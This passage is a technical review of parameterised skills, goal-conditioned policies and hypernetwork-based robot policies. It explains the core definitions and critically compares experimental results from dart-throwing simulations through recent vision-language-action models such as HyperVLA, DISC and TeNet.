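# Parameterised skills and goal-conditioned policies as a route to general task competence in artificial agents

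## Background: how one agent can be given many tasks

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it observes. A parameterised skill is a function that takes a description of a task and returns the settings of a policy that solves it. A goal-conditioned policy is one fixed policy that receives the goal as an extra input. Both ideas come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, though many of the robots that now use them learn by copying recorded demonstrations instead. Both are meant to let one agent do many tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces an agent that does only one, and training a separate agent for each of ten thousand tasks is impractical.

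### One throw at one spot

As an example, a robot arm holding a ball faces a wall 4 metres wide and 3 metres high. A person names the spot the ball should hit.

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps, each perhaps a fraction of a second long. At every step the agent senses the state s (here the angles of the joints, how fast they turn, and whether the ball is still in the hand). It then picks an action a, such as applying a torque to a motor or releasing the ball. The world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which for the throw might be 1 when the ball lands within 5 centimetres of the spot and 0 otherwise. One attempt, from wind-up to impact, is an episode.

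The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In practice it is a formula or a neural network with N adjustable numbers, called the policy parameters θ. Learning means changing θ. The return is the sum of rewards over the episode. Researchers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step of delay, so that earlier success counts for more.

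A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For the thrower, ignoring the discount, V(s) is the probability that the current throw will end in a hit. The action-value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent can use these values to improve its policy. If it knows Q exactly and switches to the action with the highest Q in every state, the new policy is at least as good as the old one everywhere, and repeated rounds of estimating and switching lead to the best possible policy. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) treats a value function as a precise question about future reward and the agent's estimate as the answer.

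All of this concerns a single spot. If the person points half a metre to the left, the arm and the physics stay the same, but the reward changes, and so does every value. The old policy would still hit the original spot because it was learned for the old reward.

Training a separate policy for each spot, the obvious remedy, would take too long. In the dart-throwing simulation in *Learning Parameterized Skills* (da Silva, Konidaris and Barto, 2012), an arm that started from scratch needed about 22 policy updates per target, with 20 throws per update, or about 440 throws. Dividing the wall into 10-centimetre squares gives 1,200 targets, which would take 528,000 throws, or about two months at one throw every ten seconds. If the person could also choose among ten ball speeds, training would take nearly two years, and the arm would still have no policy for speeds between those ten. Each further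 thing a person might specify would multiply the number of throws again. Separate policies also make no use of the fact that throws at neighbouring spots are nearly the same.

### Two constructions

Let τ stand for the task parameters, here the two coordinates of the spot, and let T be the set of all values τ can take. Da Silva and colleagues define a parameterised skill as a function

Θ: T → R^N

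that maps each τ to a full list of N policy parameters. The best such function is the one that maximises

∫ P(τ) J(π_Θ(τ), τ) dτ.

Here J(π, τ) is the expected return of policy π on task τ, and P(τ) describes how often task τ comes up. For each spot on the wall, the formula scores the policy with the settings that Θ returns for that spot. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to the spots people ask for more often. Without Θ, a single θ would have to serve for every τ, so the arm would make the same throw whatever the command. If the commands were spread evenly over the wall, it would hit fewer than one in a thousand of the requested spots.

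The goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) leaves the network's weights alone and feeds in the goal g next to the state. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, train it to maximise the expected discounted return

E_g [ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, g) ]

with g drawn evenly from the set of goals. R(s,g) is the reward for being in state s when the goal is g. Others allow any distribution over goals and average over starting states as well, as *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. With g written for τ, this is the same kind of average as the integral above.

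The policies themselves are also closer than they look. The first layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b, the biases. When the input is the state with the goal appended, the product splits in two:

W_s s + W_g g + b.

During an episode g does not change, so W_g g + b is constant. *Feature-wise transformations*, an article on how networks take in side information, explains that appending an input to a layer is equivalent to adding a bias that depends on that input. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2s + 3g − 1) is active only when s exceeds 0.5 if g = 0, but whenever s exceeds −1 if g = 1. Thousands of such shifts, passed through further layers, can produce completely different behaviour.

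A goal-conditioned policy of this sort is therefore a parameterised skill in which Θ(g) changes only the first layer's biases. Conversely, any parameterised skill can be written as one function of state and goal by defining π(a|s,g) as π_Θ(g)(a|s). With large enough networks, each construction can do whatever the other can, but they differ in how much of the policy changes with the goal.

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) reserves "task" for cases where the dynamics of the world may change, as with a heavier ball, and "goal" for cases where only the reward changes. Da Silva's definition covers both. Usage still varies. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates multi-goal from multi-task learning, while Matthews and colleagues note that their multi-goal setting is sometimes called multi-task learning. The distinction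 affects whether an agent can reuse recorded experience. If only the reward changes, a throw that missed one spot still shows how to hit the spot where it landed. Relabelling relies on this by treating recorded experience as if another goal had been commanded. If the ball changes too, the same throw may land somewhere else.

### Where the goal enters, and what it costs

Da Silva and colleagues considered the goal-as-input design in 2012 and listed four objections to it. First, the task features stay constant through an episode, which makes learning across tasks slow. Second, the approximator has to grow to capture how those features interact with the state. Third, sample policies cannot be learned in parallel and then combined. Fourth, if the mix of tasks shifts, there is no simple way to adapt the single policy. The second objection is much weaker now, because it depends on basis functions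 being chosen by hand, and deep networks learn their own features. Schaul and colleagues answered the third by arguing that a method that predicts policy parameters needs complete episodes for each task, whereas a value function with a goal input can learn about all goals from whatever the agent is doing.

Recent successors to the parameterised skill use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. *HyperVLA* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to movements. The hypernetwork runs once, at the start of an episode, on the instruction and the first image. It generates a policy of about 0.1 million weights, which works from the output of an 86-million-weight image encoder shared by all tasks. After that, only the encoder and the policy run, and each step takes 4 milliseconds.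 OpenVLA, a conventional model that runs all of its 7.6 billion weights at every step, takes 482 milliseconds per step on the same graphics card.

A good part of HyperVLA's speed must come from its single linear output layer and its small image encoder, so the gap does not reflect the hypernetwork alone. Octo, another conventional model, has about 100 million weights active at run time, hardly more than HyperVLA, but still takes 96 milliseconds. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the many passes Octo makes to produce an action.

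*DISC* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generates more of the policy, producing all of a controller's roughly 0.74 million weights from the instruction alone. Some part of the policy is presumably still shared across tasks, because the image encoder the paper names, a standard network called ResNet-18, is more than ten times that size.

An agent can also use the goal only to select among a network's outputs. Matthews and colleagues trained a network that takes only the state and outputs action-values for every goal at once. This makes learning very efficient, but the network has to spread its capacity over all the goals at every step, and on some easy goals it did worse than a network that received the goal as input.

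### What can serve as a goal

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, describes a goal as needing both a compact representation that the agent can take as input and a way to assess progress towards it. The second requirement is usually harder to meet.

A goal that specifies an exact state is easy to encode and reward. "Ball at 1.2 metres across, 0.8 up" is two numbers, and the reward is 1 when the ball gets there. Most research benchmarks use goals of this type, such as the floor position that a simulated four-legged robot should walk to. But people seldom want one exact state. Someone who asks for the dishes to be washed will accept many arrangements of clean plates, and "hit the wall anywhere above the line" has infinitely many solutions. Goals like these are conditions on states, and one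 state can meet several conditions at once. Matthews and colleagues built a set of 512 such goals for Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. Exact states would be useless as goals there because the agent never meets the same observation twice, but a condition like having one piece of wood still applies in each new world.

A reward function is even more general, because it can specify tasks where no end state defines success, such as "hit the spot with as little effort as possible" or "spin as fast as you can". To pass a reward function to a network, someone first has to reduce it to numbers, for example a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.2 on energy saved.

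A task can also be given as a sentence, such as "Hit the red patch to the left of the clock". Such an instruction is easy for a person to give, but the training program needs a way to check whether the agent has carried it out. In one method described in *Reinforcement Learning*, a vision-language model turns the camera image and the sentence into two lists of numbers, and the reward is their cosine similarity. The agent's performance is therefore limited by how accurately the model judges success. HyperVLA and DISC avoid this judging during training by learning from demonstrations that already come with instructions.

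### From a table of distances to a universal value function

The goal as an input is at least as old as Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, whose example of a use was a delivery robot that gets a new destination each time it arrives. Her algorithm, DG-learning, keeps a table DG(s,a,g) with the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the first action is a. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and finds itself in s′. It then moves the entry part of the way towards

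1 + min_a′ DG(s′,a′,g),

that is, one step plus the shortest estimated distance from where it now stands. To act, it looks up the current state and goal and takes the action with the smallest entry.

The calculation uses g only to find the right entry. The step from s to s′ is equally informative about every goal, so the agent can update its entries for all goals after each move, whichever one it was pursuing. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling reports that with this change DG-learning learned to handle changing goals with about a tenth of the data that standard Q-learning needed. However, the memory required grows with the square of the number of states, so a world with 10,000 states and four actions takes 400 million entries. Kaelbling's remedy was a network of landmarks, in which the agent aims for the next landmark until it is near its goal.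 This saved memory and sped up early learning, but made routes slightly longer. Neither version could estimate values for a pair of state and goal it had no entry for.

Horde, in 2011, applied the idea to a physical robot and allowed goals other than reaching a place. It consists of many small learners, which Sutton and colleagues call demons. Each has its own reward function, value function and rule for when an attempt ends, but all of them learn from the same stream of experience. In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 time steps while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, and all eight learned nearly optimal behaviour. A single demon controlling the robot took about 25,000 steps to do as well, so training eight one after another would have taken twice as long. In another experiment, the robot wandered around a pen for eight and a half hours.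 Afterwards, when one demon's policy controlled it, it typically turned towards a lamp and drove straight to it, which it had done only by chance, if at all, while wandering. Horde's weakness is that each new goal needs a new demon, which has to learn from scratch.

Schaul and colleagues replaced the list with one function V(s,g;θ), the universal value function approximator, where θ now denotes the weights of a value network. A version that uses action-values instead of state values directly gives a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the action with the highest Q(s,a,g). Their preferred training method starts from a table of known values with a row per state and a column per goal. It first finds a short list of numbers for each row and column, so that multiplying a row's list by a column's list entry by entry and summing the results gives the value in the table. It then trains one network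 to produce a row's numbers from a description of the state, and another to produce a column's numbers from a description of the goal. The second network can therefore also process goals that had no column in the table. On small grid worlds, this method learned about ten times faster than training a single network on the values directly.

When a random half of the goals in a one-room grid world were held out of training, the function still gave useful values for them. Schaul and colleagues then set a harder test in a four-room maze, with all the training goals in three rooms and the test goals in the fourth. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and perfect behaviour 100, the policy scored 24, give or take 8, which is clearly better than chance but far from competent. The policy also had two advantages. The fourth room's squares had appeared in training as positions, though never as goals,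 and training used the correct values, which an agent in the world would have to estimate.

### Generality and controllability

Matthews and colleagues say that goal-conditioned learning offers a promising route to "general and steerable policies". A policy can have one of these properties without the other. A thrower might be able to hit any spot on the wall but confuse left with right when told where to aim. Another might obey every command it understands but understand only six commands.

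General task competence means acceptable performance over a wide range of tasks, including ones the agent never trained on. A high average over the training tasks is therefore weak evidence of it. The objective can also hide failures. If one command in twenty concerns the top corners of the wall, an arm that always misses them can still score 95 per cent. Zero-shot success, meaning success on new tasks without further practice, is better evidence, but its strength depends on how new the tasks are. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, observe that a network which takes a task description as input generalises by interpolation. In the maze, filling gaps between familiar goals is a very different problem from reaching a region that has no familiar goals.

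Success on a task labelled "unseen" is weak evidence of generality by itself. In HyperVLA's simulated tests on one robot arm, success rates were 48 and 21 per cent on two tasks from the training data, and 39 and 52 per cent on two tasks with new instructions, so the new tasks were easier on average. A test of generality has to vary what the agent must do as well as where the objects lie. It also has to include tasks with a long horizon (the number of steps over which the agent must act), because an agent can know every short movement and still fail to put them in order.

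Controllability is the degree to which changing the command changes the behaviour to match. Ordinary success rates can be a badly misleading measure of it. If a pan is on the table only in episodes where the task is to move the pan, a policy can succeed every time by looking at the table and ignoring the command. Testing controllability therefore requires changing the command while keeping the scene fixed.

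Ren and colleagues did this on a real robot, with three objects, three containers and all nine pairings as instructions in the same cluttered workspace. DISC succeeded in 86.4 per cent of trials. Octo, the best of the conventional designs, succeeded in 78.5 per cent after being retrained on the same demonstrations. Ren and colleagues rightly conclude that the instruction drives DISC's behaviour, but the same reasoning shows that Octo did not ignore its instructions either, because a policy that did could match the command in at most one trial in nine, about 11 per cent. It is less clear how well Octo told similar instructions apart. Ren and colleagues report that it often found the right location but got the orientation wrong, which could simply be a lack of skill. They also report that it did much worse where the containers were hard to tell apart, with 53.3 per cent for the red apple and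 the large red bowl, and they take this as a sign that the scene was driving its behaviour. But DISC's lowest score was also 53.3 per cent, for the green apple and the same bowl, and a success rate cannot show whether either result came from a lack of skill or from confusing one instruction with another.

They also claim that generating all the weights from language gives a structural guarantee that the policy won't infer the task from the scene instead of the instruction. That seems too strong, because a hypernetwork can still return almost the same weights for every instruction. If each training scene comes with only one task, a single policy that infers the task from the scene will fit the demonstrations perfectly. In the same nine-task test, an older hypernetwork design, HyperZero, scored 18.5 per cent and often failed because it closed its gripper on air.

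Good evidence that commands control an agent's behaviour requires a record of what the agent did when it failed, because going to the wrong bowl and fumbling at the right one need different fixes. It also requires tests in which a familiar scene suggests one task and the command names another, because scene and command always agreed in training.

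## Robot experiments that predict a policy's parameters from the task

A parameterised skill saves work only if an agent can learn it from far fewer tasks than it will later have to solve. In 2012, da Silva and colleagues proposed a method that assumes similar tasks have similar solutions. If policy parameters θ solve the throw at one spot, slightly different parameters should solve the throw a centimetre to the left. As the target moves along the wall, the solutions should then trace out a smooth surface in the space of possible parameters. That surface should have only about as many dimensions as there are ways to vary the task, however many numbers θ contains. Da Silva and colleagues also expected breaks in the surface, where no small adjustment reaches the next target and the arm needs a different kind of throw.

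### From solved targets to a skill

The method has four steps.

1. Draw a sample of tasks and solve each one by ordinary reinforcement learning. Every solved task gives a pair, the task parameters τ and a θ that works for them.
2. Examine the solutions and estimate D, the number of separate smooth surfaces they lie on.
3. Train a classifier χ that takes τ and returns the number of the surface where its solution should lie.
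4. For each surface, fit N regressions, each of which predicts one policy parameter from τ.

When a new task arrives, the classifier picks a surface i and the regressions for that surface fill in the policy:

Θ(τ) = [Φ_i,1(τ), …, Φ_i,N(τ)], with i = χ(τ).

Fitting the parameters one at a time assumes they are roughly independent for any given task. If they aren't, a single regression can predict all of them together.

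The test used a simulated arm that throws darts in a two-dimensional room 4 metres wide and 3 metres high. The arm has three links but only one motor, at the second joint, so the other joints move only in response to that joint's motion. The targets can be anywhere on the two walls or the ceiling, which have a combined length of 10 metres.

The arm's policy is a dynamic movement primitive, a standard way to write a smooth movement as a short list of numbers. A damped spring pulls the joint towards a final position g, while a learned force f bends the path on the way:

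κ v̇ = K(g − x) − Qv + (g − x₀) f, κ ẋ = v.

Here x and v are position and velocity, a dot means rate of change, and x₀ is the starting position. K and Q set the stiffness and damping of the spring, and κ stretches or compresses the movement in time. The force f combines 35 bump-shaped functions spread over the throw, and each function's weight controls the force at one stage. The weights, the final position g and the moment of release make up the 37 policy parameters.

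Da Silva and colleagues used a search algorithm called PoWER to solve 60 random targets. For each target, PoWER made 20 throws with slightly different settings, moved θ towards the settings that earned the most reward, and repeated this until a dart landed within 5 centimetres of the target. To save time, the researchers started each search from the solution to an earlier target. Because a local search tends to stop at the nearest solution that works, this may have made the solutions look smoother than independent searches would have.

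They then ran ISOMAP, an algorithm that estimates how many separate surfaces a set of points forms and how many dimensions each one has. It found two surfaces, with the break between them almost directly above the arm, so targets on the left and right need different kinds of throw. A linear classifier could separate the two sets of targets. The estimated intrinsic dimension was 2, which da Silva and colleagues expected because two coordinates describe a target. That can't be the full explanation, since the targets lie along a strip and the angle from the arm is enough to identify any one of them. Perhaps the search settled on different good throws for similar targets.

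The classifier prevents averaging across the break, which would ruin the throw. Suppose one policy parameter sets the direction and strength of the swing. It has to be −6 for a target just left of the point overhead, and +6 for a target just to the right. A single smooth regression through both examples returns about 0 for a target between them, and an arm with a swing of 0 doesn't throw. More examples near the break would shrink the bad region without removing it. With the classifier, each regression is fitted to examples with only one sign, so the middle target gets a swing near −6 or near +6, and either should land the throw close to the target.

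### How good the predicted throws were

On 15 new targets, the predicted parameters came within 6 per cent of a known good solution after 6 examples, and the error levelled off at around 3 per cent after about 15 examples. But small errors in 37 parameters can add up to a large error at the wall. When the arm executed the predicted policy with no further practice, the dart missed by 70 centimetres on average after 10 examples and by 30 centimetres after 24. A throw had to land within 5 centimetres of the target to count as a solution.

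Da Silva and colleagues call an error of 70 centimetres reasonable for a 10-metre strip, but copying the throw for the nearest solved target would probably have done at least as well. If 24 solved targets lie at random along 10 metres, a new target is on average about 21 centimetres from the nearest one, so the copied throw would miss by little more than that. With 10 solved targets, the average distance is about 50 centimetres. The first throws therefore show that solutions carry over to nearby targets, but not that the regressions improve on copying.

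The benefit is clearer after some practice. When the arm started from the prediction of a skill trained on 9 examples, it needed 4 policy updates per target instead of 22. With 20 or more examples, it needed about 2, which is 40 throws instead of 440. Learning 20 examples takes up to 440 updates, and the skill then saves about 20 per target, so it takes roughly 22 further targets to save as many updates as the examples required. Copying the nearest solution might give a similar head start in a family this small.

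### Adjusting a known movement on real robots

A robot that already knows one good movement can adapt it by predicting far fewer numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning to Adjust Parametrized Motor Primitives to New Situations*, Kober, Wilhelm and colleagues (2012) kept the shape of a movement primitive and adapted only a small set of global settings, called meta-parameters. In the equation above, g and κ are the natural candidates. A robot that knows one table-tennis stroke can change where the stroke ends and how long it takes without changing the weights that determine its shape. The robot uses reinforcement learning to learn a mapping from the situation to these settings, which gives an average value and an uncertainty for each meta-parameter.

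Kober and colleagues predicted policy parameters from the task for dart throwing, table-tennis strokes and ball throwing, using four physical robots that ranged from a light research arm to an industrial Kuka. Their experiments are stronger evidence of practical use than results from a simulated arm. The method assumes that one basic movement, suitably adjusted, covers the whole family of tasks. Da Silva and colleagues point out that it doesn't allow for breaks in the mapping from task to parameters, so it could struggle with a family like their darts tasks, where the left and right sides need different throws.

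They also describe a still simpler case from 2011, in which Hausknecht and Stone taught a Sony Aibo robot dog to kick a ball a chosen distance. The two researchers varied a single policy parameter they already knew mattered, measured how far the ball went, fitted a quadratic curve and inverted it. This worked because people had already found the right parameter, and methods that use meta-parameters depend on human knowledge in much the same way. The 2012 dart method relies more on data. In a 2015 thesis, da Silva and colleagues applied it to a physical robot, the iCub humanoid, which learned to throw a plastic ball at a target board.

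### Choosing what to practise

In both 2012 studies, the researchers drew practice tasks at random, which is wasteful when some parts of the task space are harder than others. In *Active Learning of Parameterized Skills*, da Silva, Konidaris and Barto (2014) let the agent choose its practice tasks by estimating how much each one would improve the skill as a whole.

The agent keeps a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that predicts how well the current skill would do on every task and how uncertain that prediction is. To evaluate a candidate task τ, it imagines practising τ and doing as well as it could reasonably hope, which here means the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval. It updates the model with this imagined result and computes the average gain over all tasks:

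EISP(τ) = ∫ P(τ′) [μ̂(τ′) − μ(τ′)] dτ′.

Here μ is the current prediction and μ̂ is the prediction after the imagined practice. Suppose that practising target A would raise predicted performance by 6 points at A and nowhere else, while practising B would raise it by 2 points at each of ten targets. If all the targets are equally likely, practising B is worth more than three times as much. The model also has to discount old results, because a skill keeps improving, so a poor score from twenty tasks ago may no longer hold. It does this with a similarity measure that ties together results from about the same time.

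The test was a simulated catapult on 50 randomly generated mountainous terrains. The task parameter τ is the horizontal distance to the target, and the policy has two parameters, launch angle and speed. The agent never observes the terrain, so neighbouring targets on either side of a ridge can need very different launches even though their values of τ are similar.

Da Silva and colleagues compared their rule with choosing tasks at random, choosing them in proportion to how often they would come up, and two standard rules from the optimisation literature. Their rule produced the best skills. Expected improvement, one of the standard rules, did worst because it kept refining individual tasks that the skill already handled well. The other standard rule always chose the task with the lowest predicted performance, so it kept returning to targets that the skill might never hit. On one terrain,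 the new rule spent little practice on nearby targets, even though these came up often, because a few examples there generalised to the rest. It spent much more on a difficult stretch at the far end, until it predicted no further gain. Random practice would presumably do about as well on a family of tasks with no difficult stretches.

### Generating a whole network

The 2012 method doesn't extend to large neural networks. It needs a solved policy for every example, and it assumes that similar tasks have similar solutions. Two networks can behave identically but have very different weights, for instance if the same units appear in a different order, so a regression fitted to independently trained networks has no consistent target.

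Hypernetworks get round this because their training never compares weights with weights. In the usual setup, each training example is one moment from a recorded demonstration, with an observation o, the demonstrator's action a and the instruction l. The hypernetwork H, which has its own weights φ, turns l into a full set of policy weights. The resulting policy turns o into an action, and the loss is the squared distance between that action and the recorded one:

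L(φ) = E ‖π(o; H_φ(l)) − a‖².

The error signal passes back through the generated policy into the hypernetwork, and training adjusts φ. Any weights that produce the right actions are acceptable. Training with squared error can still produce an average, but of actions rather than weights. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the single prediction with the lowest squared error goes straight into it.

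Hypernetworks are notoriously hard to train, and Xiong and colleagues derive one reason while explaining the design of HyperVLA. The last layer of their hypernetwork computes each policy weight as

θ_i = Σ_j e_j φ_ij,

where e is a summary of the instruction and the first camera image, 128 numbers long. If e stays fixed, one step of gradient descent on φ with step size α changes θ_i by

−α (Σ_j e_j²) ∂L/∂θ_i.

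Training θ directly would give the same expression without the sum. An earlier layer scales the entries of e so that their squares average 1, which makes the sum 128 and the step 128 times too large. Dividing e by √128, about 11.3, corrects this. The algebra holds for plain gradient descent but not for the more complicated optimisers in common use, yet the division still helped. Without it, success fell from 39 to 19 per cent on one of the two tasks with new instructions and from 52 to 31 per cent on the other, although the second pair has wide error margins. The division made little difference on the tasks from the training data.

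Size is another difficulty, because a hypernetwork that outputs all the weights from one final layer needs a connection from every unit in the previous layer to every weight it generates. If that previous layer has 48 units, generating a policy of 0.74 million weights requires about 36 million connections. Ren and colleagues avoid this in DISC by working in two stages. One network proposes a rough set of weights for the instruction, and a second improves them over several rounds, with components that imitate a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. The second network is trained beforehand and computes its corrections without data or a loss, so no optimisation takes place when it runs.

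### Is generating the weights better than adding an input?

*HyperVLA* gives the weakest test of this, because its design differs from those of its rivals in so many ways. All the models learned from the same collection of robot demonstrations. In simulation, HyperVLA succeeded on 63 per cent of tasks with one robot arm and 40 per cent with another, against 45 and 36 per cent for the much larger OpenVLA. After fine-tuning on four sets of ten new tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task, HyperVLA averaged 89 per cent and OpenVLA 77. But when Xiong and colleagues replaced HyperVLA's pretrained image encoder with one trained from scratch, success with the two arms fell to 31 and 5 per cent. Every task shares the encoder, so a large part of the result comes from weights that don't depend on the instruction. HyperVLA's clearest advantage is that it needs less computing to train. Training took one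 day on 4 modest graphics cards, whereas OpenVLA took 14 days on 64 larger ones.

*Hyper-GoalNet* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) offers a better-controlled comparison. Its hypernetwork takes the current camera image and a picture of the desired outcome, such as a coffee machine with its lid closed over the capsule, and generates a new policy at every step. During training, the goal is a random later frame from the same demonstration, so it is always reachable.

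They also shape the image encoder, which reduces each image to a short list of numbers z. One extra loss makes the next z predictable from the current z and the action. Another penalises any step of a demonstration that moves away from the goal:

max(0, d(z_next, z_goal) − d(z_now, z_goal)),

where d is the distance between two lists. If the distance goes from 5 to 4, the penalty is 0, and if it goes from 5 to 7, the penalty is 2. The distance can also tell the robot when it has finished, though not perfectly. On the hardest coffee setting it signalled success in 74 per cent of runs, when the true rate was 62.

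Hyper-GoalNet succeeded in 52 per cent of trials across 12 settings of five simulated tasks, compared with 32 per cent for C-BeT, a transformer that receives the goal image as an input. Two older methods with a goal input scored zero in every setting. Zhou and colleagues attribute these zeros to overfitting, but baselines that never succeed are weak evidence about goal inputs in general. The gap was much larger on a real robot arm, where Hyper-GoalNet succeeded in 58 of 60 trials and C-BeT in 21.

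The most informative result is a control experiment on the coffee task, where Zhou and colleagues gave C-BeT the same image-encoder shaping as Hyper-GoalNet. C-BeT's success rate rose from 55 to 69 per cent, against 77 for Hyper-GoalNet. Without shaping, Hyper-GoalNet fell to 31 per cent, well below the ordinary C-BeT, so shaping matters more here than where the goal enters the policy. The 8-point gap between the shaped versions could also be due to chance, with 50 trials at each of three difficulty levels. The unshaped scores need care too, because C-BeT scored 92, 0 and 74 per cent on the three levels, and the zero looks more like a failed training run than a limit of the design. The real-arm comparison didn't include a shaped C-BeT, so how much of that large gap would have remained is unknown.

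A variant that generates the weights only once, from the goal image alone, scored 50 per cent over the 12 settings, almost the same as the full version. This suggests that regenerating the policy at each step adds very little.

*TeNet* (Bighashdel and Luck, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for generating weights. It passes a written task description through a large language model, and a hypernetwork turns the output into a policy with only 40,000 weights. The policy works from exact positions and velocities instead of images, and it can run 9,300 times a second. On simulated sets of 10 and 50 manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or placing an object, TeNet succeeded in 99 and 98 per cent of trials respectively. Prompt-DT, a transformer given a short expert recording of the task, reached 73 and 61 per cent.

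Those two systems also differ in their input, which is text for one and a demonstration for the other. Bighashdel and Luck therefore added a hypernetwork to Prompt-DT and kept the demonstrations. Its success rate rose to 99 and 97 per cent. A larger version of the original Prompt-DT, with 39 million weights, scored only 74 and 58 per cent. Generating weights therefore clearly helped in this architecture, and extra size didn't explain the gain.

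Task inputs may still work on such tasks. Octo, which receives the instruction as an input, reached 90.6 per cent on 45 tasks from the same benchmark family when Ren and colleagues tested it, even though it had to work from camera images. Prompt-DT may just make poor use of its input.

That result comes from the DISC study, the fairest broad comparison. Ren and colleagues trained eight systems from scratch on the same demonstrations, with the same image and text encoders and about 30 million weights each. LIBERO-90 is a set of 90 simulated household tasks, and Meta-World is the family of manipulation tasks also used in the TeNet study.

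| System | Role of the instruction | LIBERO-90 (%) | Meta-World (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | generates the weights | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| OTTER | input | 86.6 | – |
| VQ-BeT | input | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Octo | input | 84.7 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Policy | input | 75.2 | 44.5 |
| HyperZero | generates the weights | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| HyPoGen | generates the weights | 46.1 | 73.8 |
| DiT | input | 40.1 | 42.9 |

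DISC comes first on both benchmarks, and its lead on LIBERO-90 grows from about 1 point on single-object tasks to 8 on long ones. But the two older hypernetworks score lower on LIBERO-90 than most of the systems that take the instruction as an input. The equal size limit probably lowered their scores. HyperZero generates weights directly from a layer of only 48 units, which uses up the whole limit, as the arithmetic above shows. The spread in scores within each design is far larger than the gap between the best systems of each, so the quality of the hypernetwork seems to matter more than the decision to use one.

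Ren and colleagues also retrained the systems on 50 paraphrases of each instruction and tested them on new wordings. DISC still scored highest on LIBERO-90, with 85.4 per cent against 80.6 for Octo, which they take as a sign that it captures the meaning of a task. But DISC scored 9 points lower than on the original test, while Octo scored only 4 lower. This suggests that DISC stayed ahead because it started from a higher score, and that it may be more sensitive to wording than Octo.

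### The 2012 objections, judged by these comparisons

One of da Silva and colleagues' four objections to adding τ to the state was that learning across tasks would be slow. Training from recordings largely removes this problem. When any later frame of a demonstration can serve as the goal, the same observation is paired with many different goals, so the network can learn directly how the right action depends on the goal. Ren and colleagues say that DISC can need more memory and longer training than a comparable policy with fixed weights, so the objection may now apply more to hypernetworks than to policies that take τ as part of the state.

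They also argued that the policy would have to grow to capture how task and state interact. Prompt-DT did not improve with size, which suggests that growth alone may not help and that the worry about interaction had some substance. However, Octo's score of 90.6 per cent shows that a moderately sized network can handle 45 tasks with the instruction as an input. The objection is stronger when applied to the compute and memory needed to run a policy. A policy that handles one task at a time can be tiny, and TeNet's 40,000 weights would fit on almost any robot. But DISC's small policies scored only 46 to 56 per cent on some precise book placements where π0.5, a large pretrained model, reached 75 to 95.

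Another objection was that one shared policy gives no way to learn sample policies in parallel and combine them afterwards. The 2012 method allowed this, which was a real advantage because twenty robots could solve twenty targets independently. The objection no longer favours generating weights, because hypernetworks learn from all tasks together and never use a separately solved policy, and people can collect demonstrations in parallel for either design.

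Da Silva and colleagues said that a single policy is hard to adapt when the mix of tasks shifts, and they listed the same difficulty as an open problem for their own method. The mix stayed fixed during training in all of these comparisons. The closest test is DISC's, on new tasks with 1 to 20 demonstrations each. The hypernetwork generates a policy for the new instruction, and fine-tuning changes only that policy, so it does not affect the other tasks. DISC learned faster than Octo and had some success with one or three demonstrations, when the diffusion policies had almost none. The systems that take the instruction as an input were fine-tuned by training small add-on modules of equal size, which can also leave the original network unchanged. DISC therefore has an advantage in learning one more task, but nobody has shown that either design is better when the whole mix changes.

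### What a small family of tasks can show

The dart experiment covers one strip of wall. It can show that solutions vary smoothly, that they break where the kind of movement changes, and that an agent can reuse a few of them. It can also rule out methods, because one that fails on 10 metres of wall is unlikely to succeed in a kitchen. It is harder to extrapolate from it how many examples a more complex task family would need. With 24 targets along one dimension, the dart missed by 30 centimetres. At the same density, a family with three independent parameters would need 24³ examples, or nearly 14,000. Smoothness and well-chosen practice should reduce that number, perhaps a great deal, but neither the dart experiment nor the one-parameter catapult experiment can show by how much.

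TeNet gives some idea of how much data a larger family of tasks needs. In a simulated task of picking up an object and placing it at a given spot, success on held-out versions was 80 per cent when the task set contained 50 versions, and it reached 99 per cent only with 1,600. Bighashdel and Luck acknowledge that success may have risen because a larger set leaves smaller gaps between training and test tasks.

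In a related experiment, Bighashdel and Luck trained policies for a simulated running animal on target speeds up to 3.0 metres per second. TeNet closely matched new speeds within that range. When instructed to run at 3.5, the animal ran at about 3. Bighashdel and Luck attribute this to the physical limits of the simulated body, but a skill that can't extrapolate would give the same result, because 3.0 was also the fastest speed in training.

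DISC's main benchmarks involve a much wider variety of actions, but they test it on the same instructions it was trained on, with the objects and robot in new positions, so high scores are little evidence of zero-shot ability. In all these studies, people also decided in advance what could vary. A skill that takes two coordinates as input can aim a dart at any point on the wall, but no coordinates can specify a different task, such as catching the dart.

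## Simulation experiments on learning many goals from the same experience

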